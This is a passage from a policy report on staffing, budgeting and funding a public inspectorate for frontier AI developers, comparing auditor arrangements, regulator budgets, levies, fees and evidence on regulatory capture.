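None of the AI arrangements has any of the four changes that Gujarat tested. Illinois and California ban payments that depend on the result, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. Gujarat's old system also had rules on competence, limits on repeat work and a threat to strike off dishonest auditors, and 29% of its readings still falsely showed compliance.

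Frontier AI auditors may behave better than Gujarat's did. They would have a few famous clients, journalists would read their published reports, and a group like METR would lose its reputation, its main asset, if it were caught lying. But they have fewer possible clients, so losing one would hurt them more.

Illinois could copy most of the Gujarat design without hiring many staff. Its emergency management agency could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one for each developer, leaving out any with a conflict of interest. Developers would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the agency would pay the auditor from it. With few qualified auditors, the same ones would soon return to the same developers, so the state would also need to bar auditors from taking a job with a developer for a year or more after auditing it.

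Checks on AI developers would be easier to repeat than those in Gujarat in one respect. A plant's pollution can change between visits, but a developer can preserve an exact version of a model, so a second team can rerun the same test and read the same access log. Judgements, such as whether a safeguard is strong enough, are harder to check because two honest experts may disagree. If pay depended on agreement, auditors would write what they expected the second team to write. Accuracy payments should therefore cover only facts that a second team can verify.

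### What public inspectors should keep

Private auditors are well suited to slow, regular work, such as the annual review of a developer's management, access logs and most of its published safety claims. The inspectorate should still choose the auditors and the random sample of claims to check, receive the auditors' full reports, and repeat some of their checks. It needs its own technical staff to do this; otherwise it will depend on the auditors as the FAA depended on Boeing's employees.

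Public inspectors should also lead the investigation of serious incidents, because the company has the most to hide then and only a public body can demand records and decide for itself which dates matter. It could still bring in private experts, as long as it chose and paid them. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 in June.

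Officials should also decide whether a developer broke the law and what should happen to it. An auditor can report that a developer skipped a test, but voters should be able to hold someone responsible for the decision to fine the company or withdraw its model. Some tests may also involve classified information about weapons, which a government can share with its own staff more easily than with a private firm.

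## Working out the staff and the budget

Three public bodies already test or supervise frontier models, so their budgets are a natural starting point, though none of them does the whole job of an inspectorate. The UK's AI Security Institute and the American centre, CAISI, can't compel developers to do anything. The EU's AI Office has that power but few staff to use it.

### What the existing bodies have

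The UK AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding (about $89 million at 2025 exchange rates) and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in August 2025 the Institute had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. Some of its work is research that an inspectorate wouldn't need to do. But the £66 million may leave out a large cost, because the Institute separately lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of government computing.

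Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $15 million. In a letter, US House members (2026) say Congress gave it $10 million, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, arrives at a figure of $15 million by adding one year's share of a $10 million government loan.

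The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

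The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's effort as a share of total government spending. This is a poor target because the cost of testing depends on how many models there are and how hard they are to test, not on the size of the government.

#### Which European figures overlap

The AI Office has about 145 staff, according to Dagens PS, but only its AI safety unit oversees the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit in late July, and the Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, reported 37. Touzet of SaferAI estimated about 35. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40. Her reply included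 them in the Office's total.

A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) puts the two units at 71 people combined, which leaves roughly 30 to 35 for compliance. Together, the two units that enforce rules make up about half of the AI Office. The other four units listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office* work on subjects such as robotics, innovation and health, and much of their job is to promote AI.

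On 31 July, AP reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the 38 new posts that the Commission requested in the financial statement attached to its amendments to the AI Act, which the Council of the EU has published. The requested posts, together with 15 that the Office would fill with existing staff, are for supervising AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. If they are the same posts, the expansion will do much less for the supervision of frontier models than the announcement suggested. Politis expects about 40 more positions across the two units during 2027, but these may well be the same posts again.

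Outsiders think the Office needs far more people. Touzet estimates that supervising the most capable models will probably take over 150. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. These figures cover slightly different groups of staff, so they are more useful for checking a budget than for setting one.

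### What other regulators spend on each firm

In recent years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has charged roughly $5 million a year for each operating nuclear reactor. These fees recover most of what it spends on regulating reactors, which includes licensing and research as well as inspection.

Large banks probably cost more to supervise. Eisenbach and colleagues valued 1% of the Federal Reserve's supervisory budget at $16 million, which implies a total of $1.6 billion for banks with $19 trillion in assets. If the Federal Reserve spent that money in proportion to assets, supervising a bank with $500 billion in assets would cost about $42 million a year. The true figure is probably well below that, because larger banks need fewer supervisory hours per dollar of assets.

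Aviation shows the risk of having too few staff. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had only a few dozen people to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who did checks on the agency's behalf.

An AI inspectorate would cost $50 million to $400 million if it spent $5 million to $40 million on each of ten developers. That range is too wide to be much use to a finance ministry, so it is better to estimate the budget from the work the inspectorate would have to do.

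### A budget for ten developers

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in 2026, and twelve signatories of the Seoul commitments published a safety framework. Ten developers is therefore a reasonable number to plan for.

Each developer gets a team of six inspectors. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research will have six at OpenAI. The NRC assigns as few as two resident inspectors to a plant, but regional teams support them, and a reactor changes much less from year to year than an AI model does.

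Another 60 technical specialists serve all the teams. They design tests, rerun some of the developers' tests and investigate incidents. The EU's safety unit has fewer than 60 people, and the UK has more than 60 technical staff. Thirty lawyers and investigators would match the EU's compliance unit. The Institute for Progress allows one manager or support employee for every six to ten technical staff, or up to 20 here. The total is 60 + 60 + 30 + 20 = 170 people.

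The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of an American federal employee with technical skills at about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8, the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries. It then adds 10% for other overheads and a further 10% of the subtotal for outside experts. It applies the same rate to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

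It sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5 million for a body of this size. That looks too low. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing. If ten developers each release four models a year and the inspectorate spends that much on each model, it needs $16 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because an investigation isn't the same as a test of a new model.

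| Item | Calculation | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 170 × $350,000 | 59.5 |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | 6.0 |
| Outside experts | 10% of staff and overheads | 6.5 |
| Computing | 40 models × $400,000 | 16.0 |
| Secure facilities | Assumed | 10.0 |
| Litigation reserve | Assumed | 5.0 |
| Total | | 103.0 |

The last two amounts are guesses. Secure facilities would cost less if inspectors read the most sensitive records on developers' premises. One long court case against a company with billions in revenue could use up the litigation reserve, and the government would then have to add money or settle.

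The total is $10.3 million per developer, about twice what the NRC charges for a reactor. The total is also close to Obernolte's figure for CAISI. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI could do everything the administration has asked of it for $84 million a year, or a limited version for $26 million. By the institute's percentages, $84 million would cover about 185 people, slightly more than this budget does, but less than $6 million of computing and nothing specifically for litigation. CAISI has less need for lawyers because it doesn't enforce anything.

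### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows what happens to the $103 million total when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person ($350,000) | $67 million | $175 million |
| Number of developers (10) | $82 million | $144 million |
| Computing per model ($400,000) | $95 million | $119 million |

Staff costs matter most, and they vary a great deal between governments. The Commission's financial statement budgets €7.7 million in 2027 for the 53 people who will supervise AI systems. That is €146,000 (about $173,000) per person, including some operational and administrative spending on top of pay. At this rate, an inspectorate would need about $67 million, provided it could find enough qualified people at European salaries.

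Doubling the number of developers raises the total cost by only 40%, because they share the same specialists, lawyers and facilities. For the same reason, small regulators spend more per developer. With two developers and the same shared staff, the inspectorate would still cost about $70 million, or $35 million per developer. A country with one or two frontier developers would do better to share tests and specialists with other countries, and keep only the inspectors and lawyers it needs to use its own legal powers.

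The cost of computing could far more than double, although computing looks like the least important of the three. Salaries are very unlikely to rise tenfold, but if testing a model came to cost ten times as much, computing alone would cost $160 million and the whole inspectorate $247 million.

### Hiring people whom developers also want

In 2025 the AI Office advertised jobs paying $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by most standards. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year.

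A government doesn't have to match that. The UK's Institute pays more than the normal civil service rate, and it has hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. But the Institute offers its staff research and early access to unreleased models. Checking a company's access logs is less exciting, so an inspectorate may find recruitment harder. It could combine research and inspection in one job, or pay more for a few key people. Raising the full cost of 20 senior specialists to $1 million each, which implies a salary of about $550,000, would add about $16 million to the budget. In the US this would need special authority, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops far below that salary.

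Besides money, the AI Office has had trouble hiring and keeping staff. Transformer reports that hiring took months and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Applicants have to be EU citizens, and the Office faces political pressure to balance nationalities, whereas the UK's Institute can hire people from almost anywhere for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for the Institute in 2025. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal.

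This has affected staff numbers. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In August 2026 it had about 145. A legislature that approves 170 posts should expect filling them to take two or three years, and should let the inspectorate carry over unspent money.

Many of the AI Office's jobs are also temporary. The Commission's plan for AI systems includes 48 staff outside the permanent civil service, of whom 43 would be contract agents and five would be experts on loan from national governments. In the summer, the European Commission (2026) was again looking for contract agents for the Office, with a limit on the total length of their contracts. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay. An inspector may need a year or more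 to understand how a developer works, so a contract that expires soon afterwards wastes much of that effort. The inspectorate can still rotate long-serving inspectors between developers, as the NRC does between plants.

#### Secondments and conflicts of interest

An inspectorate can borrow staff faster than it can hire them. Other parts of government can lend people who know about nuclear or biological weapons, computer security, or how to run an inspection. The Institute for Progress considers such loans a stopgap that wouldn't be enough even for a limited version of CAISI. Loans are still useful in an inspectorate's first year, and the people on loan have no financial ties to AI developers.

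Staff on loan from a developer expect to go back, so they shouldn't inspect it. Nor should they inspect its rivals, since they would learn commercial secrets. A developer's engineers can explain its systems to inspectors without joining the inspectorate.

An inspectorate can less easily do without people who have left a developer permanently. Simon Möller, who has led work on AI safety in the EU's unit, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, a colleague who has since left the Commission, had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023. Nothing suggests that either acted improperly, and the unit needs their experience. But former employees may own shares whose value depends on how the regulator treats the company. An inspectorate should require them to sell those shares and bar them from working on their former employer's cases for perhaps two years.

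Inspectors who hope to work for a developer later are probably a bigger risk, because a future salary of $1 million could matter more to them than loyalty to a former employer. The usual protection is a waiting period before they can take such a job, and the inspectorate could pay them during it. Suppose 18 of the 120 technical staff leave each year and half of them want to join a developer. Paying those nine half a year's salary would cost about $900,000, less than 1% of the budget.

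### Letting the budget grow

The Institute for Progress expects some costs to fall because, it argues, a set of tests can run for many years before it needs major updates, which frees the engineers who built it for other work. This may hold for the questions in a test, but not for the cost of running it. The same report says that evaluators have to experiment to find the setup in which a model performs best, and then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning. Models that work for longer on each task produce more to read and use more computing. An inspectorate with a fixed computing budget would have to give each model less time than a paying customer might, and would therefore underestimate what the models can do.

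The number of models may rise too, depending on where the law sets its threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Testing them all at $400,000 each would cost $41 million to $122 million in computing. Testing only the 15 or so new models a year that use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest training run would cost about $6 million a year.

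A legislature could set the staff budget for several years and set the computing budget by a formula, such as the number of covered models multiplied by the average cost of a standard test in the previous year. The inspectorate would have to publish both numbers so that legislators could see whether spending had risen because testing had become harder or the inspectorate had become wasteful. The inspectorate's budget also has to grow early. The Federal Reserve added supervisors after the 2007–09 crisis, when most of the damage was already done.

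### The case for a small body

Some governments will reasonably ask whether they need an inspectorate like this. A body that only collected and published developers' disclosures might have 30 staff, who would cost about $13 million a year at the same rates, plus a little for computing and legal fees. Developers would pay for their own tests, while journalists, researchers and whistleblowers looked for false statements. California employed no AI inspectors, yet it took OpenAI to court within months of the attack on Hugging Face. A larger inspectorate wouldn't necessarily work better either, since Gujarat's randomly assigned extra inspections achieved little.

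The EU's early experience gives this argument some support. With about 70 people in its two enforcement units, the AI Office sent binding requests to more than 30 companies in its first month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Christoph describes a similar start to the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The Commission fined nobody in the first year, but it opened proceedings against X within months, and he thinks platforms began to take the law more seriously. He gives no measurements of this, and notes that the team behind that law was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases.

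Checking whether an answer is true takes much more work than asking the question. The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in December. California complains that it learned little from OpenAI even with subpoenas. New York City's reviewers of hiring software missed most of the possible violations that state auditors later found. A small body can tell when a document is missing, but it will often have to trust what the submitted documents say. It would be weakest on models that only the developer's staff use, because no customer or journalist can see those.

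Disclosure may well be enough for developers whose models are some way behind the best. If the inspectorate kept full teams of six at the four most advanced developers and assigned two inspectors to each of the other six, it would need 36 inspectors instead of 60 and save about $10 million a year. Cutting the shared specialists would be a worse way to save money, because without them the inspectors couldn't repeat a developer's tests.

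## Who should pay for inspection

Either taxpayers or developers could afford an inspectorate that costs about $100 million a year, which is less than a dollar per American household. The choice between them matters mostly because a regulator's source of money can change how it behaves. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Funding* applies two tests: a regulator needs enough money to do its work, and the way it gets the money shouldn't distort its decisions.

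Governments differ on who pays for regulators. The OECD's *Source of funding of regulators, by sector and country* covers regulators of energy, communications, transport and water. The regulators it lists for France, Germany and Spain rely on the national budget, while those it lists for Ireland, Italy and Portugal rely on fees.

### General taxation

With tax funding, the legislature sets the regulator's budget, usually every year, and developers pay nothing directly. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI are funded this way, and so is the EU's AI Office, because the AI Act doesn't charge developers for the supervision of their models. Tax-funded inspectors have no financial reason to please a developer, and they can start work before any developer has been billed.

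However, legislators who dislike a law can cut the enforcer's budget, which attracts less attention than repealing the law. The US Congressional Budget Office reported in 2020 that Congress had cut the tax authority's funding by 20% after inflation between 2010 and 2018. The authority lost 22% of its staff and examined a much smaller share of tax returns. AI developers can afford lobbyists, so a tax-funded inspectorate could be formally independent of them but still depend on politicians they influence.

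### A levy on developers

A levy is a compulsory charge on regulated companies that pays for their regulator. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gets nearly all its money from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for work on a particular plant, and covers most other costs of regulating reactors through an annual fee that is the same for every operating reactor. Inspectors gain nothing by going easy on a plant, because the owner owes the annual fee whatever they find.

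Congress decides each year how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may spend, and the fees the NRC collects only repay the Treasury. A levy therefore spares taxpayers the cost, but it gives the regulator a secure budget only if the law also lets it spend the money directly.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, funds its online safety work through a levy on platforms with worldwide revenue of at least £250 million from the services the law covers, unless their UK revenue is less than £10 million. The first charging year is 2026–27. Ofcom paid for the earlier preparation with income from radio-spectrum licences, and will recover that money from the platforms. Because the levy is based on revenue, a large platform has to pay even if it makes a loss.

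#### The European platform fee

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission estimates each year what it will cost to supervise the largest online platforms and search engines the following year, and divides the bill among them according to their number of EU users. But a platform's fee can't exceed 0.05% of its provider's worldwide profit in the preceding financial year, according to Euronews (2025).

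The system raises enough money. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that the Commission levied €54.8 million in 2025 and that every company paid on time. The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million that year on the work the fee covers but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

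Because the fee is capped at 0.05% of profit, loss-making companies pay nothing, however large they are. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, confirmed that it would pay nothing in the first year, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reports that Meta and the owner of TikTok complained that loss-making rivals escaped the fee even if they had more users or made more work for the regulator. Amazon made a loss in 2022. By early 2026, it was challenging its fee for 2025 in court.

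On 10 September 2025, Meta and TikTok won a narrow ruling from the EU's General Court, which annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had counted each platform's users with a common method based on data from other companies, and had set out that method in the decisions that told each company what to pay. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the court found no error in the companies' duty to pay. It kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

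The court didn't decide whether the Commission's user data were reliable, as Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*. In March 2026, both judgments were under appeal and 11 cases about the fee were pending, up from the five Euronews counted a year earlier. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars were suing over a few million euros each, so AI developers would probably contest even a small levy.

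#### New York's assessments

New York will charge developers for its new AI office. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, requires the Department of Financial Services to recover all direct and indirect costs of administering the law from large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". These are frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier versions of the bill had no such charge, and neither does California's law.

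The Act doesn't define "pro rata". The Department could divide the cost equally, or by revenue, computing power or number of models, and the bills would differ greatly depending on the method. The Department can adopt regulations, and it should use one to set the method before it sends any bills. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the Department had chosen the method arbitrarily, even though a New York court wouldn't apply EU law.

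The state's ban on operating without a current filing also covers developers that haven't paid. But the daily fine applies only to missing or false filings, and a late payer owes just an amount equal to the unpaid assessment. A developer would have little reason to pay on time unless the state were willing to enforce the ban or charged interest.

### Charges for each inspection

A regulator can also charge a company for the particular work it does for that company. The NRC charges a little over $300 an hour. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered American banks, gets most of its money from a levy but also charges $137 an hour for special examinations, according to its *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*.

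Hourly charges make a company pay for the work it causes. A developer that keeps its logs in order would have a shorter inspection and a smaller bill. But the regulator earns more by working slowly, and a company may avoid asking for advice if every conversation costs money. The regulator's income also falls in a quiet year, although it still has to keep its specialists.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies for reviewing new medicines, under a 1992 law. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and companies also pay an annual fee for approved products. In return, the FDA agreed to complete most reviews by fixed deadlines. The fees paid for many more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. The law also protects the FDA's tax funding, because the agency can collect the fees only if Congress keeps that funding above a set level.

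Deadlines can lead to hasty decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the margin of error was very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8 times. FDA staff also disputed the data. The result is better evidence against deadlines than against fees, since a tax-funded agency could promise the same deadlines.

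A developer with a launch date would want a deadline for testing even more than a drug company does. If developers paid for pre-release tests, they could reasonably expect the inspectorate to finish on time, but it should not have to approve a model by the deadline unless the tests are complete. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from handing over records slowly.

### Charges only when something is wrong

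Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) charges companies only if they break the law. Its Fee for Intervention began in October 2012, after the government decided to cut the HSE's public funding by 35% over four years. If an inspector finds a breach serious enough to put in writing, the company pays for the time the HSE spends finding it and getting it corrected. The rate started at £124 an hour and has since risen.

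Careful companies prefer this fee to a levy, because they don't have to pay for inspecting careless ones. But the HSE gets paid only if its own inspector finds a breach. An official review by Martin Temple in 2014 warned that this could damage the HSE's reputation for impartiality. At first, HSE managers held most of the seats on the panel that heard disputes about the fee. The company OCS challenged this in court, and in 2017 the HSE made the panel independent.

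The HSE has thousands of workplaces to inspect, so it can estimate how many breaches it will find each year. An AI inspectorate with only ten developers to inspect couldn't, because it might find four serious breaches one year and none the next. An inspector who knew that the budget was short would be under pressure to find a breach.

The OCC reduces this problem by adding a surcharge to its ordinary levy. PYMNTS's *OCC Hikes Assessment Rates for Large Banks* reports that the surcharge is 50% for a bank with a supervisory rating of 3 and 100% for a bank rated 4 or 5. It applies only to the levy on the first $40 billion of a bank's assets, so it adds proportionately less to the bills of the largest banks. An AI inspectorate could fund its basic budget from the ordinary levy and charge developers with unresolved findings more for extra visits.

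#### Keeping the fines

If the regulator keeps the fines it imposes, it has an even stronger reason to find violations. Fines could also bring in far more than it needs, or nothing if companies comply. A single fine of $2.1 billion, the EU's maximum for a company of OpenAI's size, would fund an inspectorate with an annual budget of $85 million for nearly 25 years.

Many American police forces can keep cash and cars that they seize as suspected proceeds of crime, and their experience is a warning. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007) found that police seized more when they could keep more of what they seized, but that local governments cut police budgets in response. The police therefore came to depend on seizures without becoming much richer.

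Britain's financial regulator used to put the fines it collected towards reducing other firms' fees, so careful firms benefited from a rival's misconduct. Since 2012 it has kept only enough to cover its enforcement costs and passed the rest to the Treasury. The same arrangement would be a sensible compromise for AI, provided that the inspectorate's staff and ordinary budget don't depend on fines.

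### Does industry money cause capture?

Capture happens when a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it regulates. The common argument is that a regulator won't be strict with the companies that pay its salaries. The best evidence comes from American banks that have two regulators with different sources of funding.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) compares how state and federal regulators rated the same state-chartered banks. Since the 1990s, a state regulator and a federal one have taken turns examining many of these banks, on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. The comparison is possible because the schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition. State regulators rely on fees from banks, whereas the two federal regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, don't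 charge banks for these examinations.

Federal regulators lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state regulators did, and state regulators often raised it again. The state regulators' leniency seems to have mattered, since the gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, and a larger gap at a particular bank predicted serious trouble there later.

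Fees are only one possible reason for the gap. Agarwal and colleagues didn't know how much each bank paid, but knew larger banks pay more. State regulators' extra leniency was about 30% greater when a bank was one standard deviation larger. That fits the argument about fees, but large banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand, and can change regulator more easily.

The study found more support for other explanations. State regulators were about 50% more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, probably because they wanted to protect jobs and lending. States that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners were also more lenient. By contrast, leniency wasn't related to measures of state corruption, and states whose examiners often moved to jobs in finance were less lenient.

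Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, studied the fees more directly, using the way banks' fees rise with their assets. They concluded that regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid more. The study is a working paper, so it deserves less weight than a published one, but it adds to the evidence that fees influence regulators.

Fees are most dangerous when a company can switch regulators and take its fees with it. American banks could do this by changing their charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did so in 2007, moving from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, provided up to 15% of the fee income of the OTS, its main regulator. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed the bank's 2008 failure largely on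 delays caused by inconsistent oversight. Congress later abolished the OTS.

OpenAI and Anthropic could each pay a much larger share of an AI inspectorate's budget than Washington Mutual paid of its regulator's. A company that pays half the budget has a lot of influence if it can leave and take its money with it, but much less if the law fixes the total budget first and makes the remaining companies cover the share of any company that leaves.

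Tax funding doesn't guarantee strictness either. The findings on training and experience suggest that an underfunded regulator can be as lenient as a captured one, because its staff don't notice problems or aren't confident enough to act on them. More money may not help unless it pays for people who know enough to challenge a company. Agarwal and colleagues found no clear relation between leniency and either the number of examiners per bank or the regulator's budget relative to the assets it supervised.

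On balance, the evidence supports funding inspection through a compulsory levy on AI developers rather than through annual tax funding. The research on banks shows that fees carry a risk, but a law can greatly reduce it by removing a company's control over what it pays and to whom. No rule can stop a future legislature from cutting a tax-funded budget. A government that trusts its legislature more than its regulator could still reasonably choose taxation.

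### What each developer would pay

The amounts below are based on a hypothetical inspectorate budget of $85 million a year, about what the Institute for Progress estimates CAISI would need for its full programme. With the $103 million budget worked out earlier, every uncapped amount would be about a fifth higher.

OpenAI's annual revenue is about $70 billion on Axios's figure, and Reuters reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Both figures project recent sales over a full year. Together they make $135 billion, so the levy would be

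$85 million ÷ $135 billion ≈ 0.06%

If both companies passed the levy on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would cost about one cent more.

The table shows how each base would divide the bill if these two companies were the only ones paying. The relative computing power and Anthropic's $5 billion profit are illustrative assumptions.

| Base for the levy | OpenAI pays | Anthropic pays | Total raised |
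|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $70 billion and $65 billion | $44.1 million | $40.9 million | $85 million |
| Computing power, if OpenAI uses twice as much | $56.7 million | $28.3 million | $85 million |
| Profit, if both make a loss | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Profit, if OpenAI makes a loss and Anthropic earns $5 billion | $0 | $85 million | $85 million |
| The same profits, with the DSA's cap of 0.05% | $0 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

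Profit is the worst base for the fee. A developer can make a large loss because it is spending heavily on training new models, which is when inspectors have the most to do. The DSA's cap of 0.05% of profit would raise too little even if both companies became extremely profitable, because they would need a combined profit of $170 billion, more than their combined revenue, to pay $85 million. The cap works for the DSA because its payers include some of the most profitable companies in the world.

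Computing power is more closely related to how dangerous a model is and how hard it is to test, and a levy based on it would also apply to a laboratory with no sales. But developers don't publish complete figures, and any disagreement about how to count computing power would also be about the size of the bill. The inspectorate probably couldn't verify the figures before sending its first bill.

Revenue is easier to check because companies already report it to auditors and tax authorities. The main difficulty is deciding which revenue counts. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If the levy covered all of it, Alphabet would pay about $64 million of the $85 million, OpenAI $11 million and Anthropic $10 million. If the levy covered only sales of AI models, Google could lower its bill by including its model in its search engine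 for free.

The simplest solution is probably to combine a flat charge with a share based on revenue. Ten developers could each pay $2 million, raising $20 million. They would split the other $65 million according to their revenue from AI products, including a reasonable estimate for models built into other services. A laboratory without sales would pay only the $2 million, and the largest companies would pay most of the rest. The legislature could base the shares on computing power instead once inspectors had checked developers' figures for a few years.

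### Protecting the budget

A levy needs a formula that neither the developers nor the inspectors can change during a dispute. The law should define the base, the year it refers to and how to divide the total, leaving only the arithmetic to officials. If OpenAI owed $44.1 million under this formula, the bill would be the same whether inspectors had found ten failings that year or none. Developers that dispute a bill should have to pay it first and get a refund if they win, so that a lawsuit doesn't stop inspections. The companies suing over the DSA fee have already paid it.

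The formula should also make the remaining companies cover the shortfall if one stops contributing. If OpenAI stopped developing frontier models in the two-company example, Anthropic's bill would rise from $40.9 million to $85 million, or about 0.13% of its revenue, which it could still afford. The inspectorate would therefore have no financial reason to go easy on OpenAI.

The legislature should set the inspectorate's budget for several years at a time, perhaps five. Congress renews the FDA's fees every five years, which gives the agency time to hire and train reviewers. But the FDA negotiates its performance goals with drug companies before each renewal. AI developers should be able to comment on a proposed budget, as anyone can, but not bargain over how fast or how often inspectors work. The budget should also adjust for inflation and testing costs, or the inspectorate will slowly shrink.

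Even a funding settlement outside the annual budget isn't permanent. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress doesn't have to vote on it each year, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the Bureau could request by nearly half. A multi-year settlement makes such cuts more visible and so harder to pass, which is probably the most a law can do to protect the funding.

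Developers shouldn't be able to choose their regulator. New York's law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so a company can't avoid the charge by moving its headquarters to Texas. If Congress later created a national inspectorate, it shouldn't let developers pick between state and federal supervision the way banks can. The OCC gives partial refunds to some banks that leave its supervision partway through a billing period, according to its *Assessment of Fees* (2019). These refunds are fair to the banks but make leaving slightly cheaper.

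Finally, the inspectorate needs a reserve for litigation, because a developer that knows the legal budget will run out has a reason to delay a case until it does. The inspectorate could put aside $5 million a year, keep what it doesn't spend until the reserve reaches $30 million, and then reduce the levy. The Commission's treatment of its DSA surplus wouldn't allow this, since the surplus goes towards later costs. If the inspectorate wins a case, the court could order the developer to repay the inspectorate's legal costs into the reserve, while any fine goes to the treasury.
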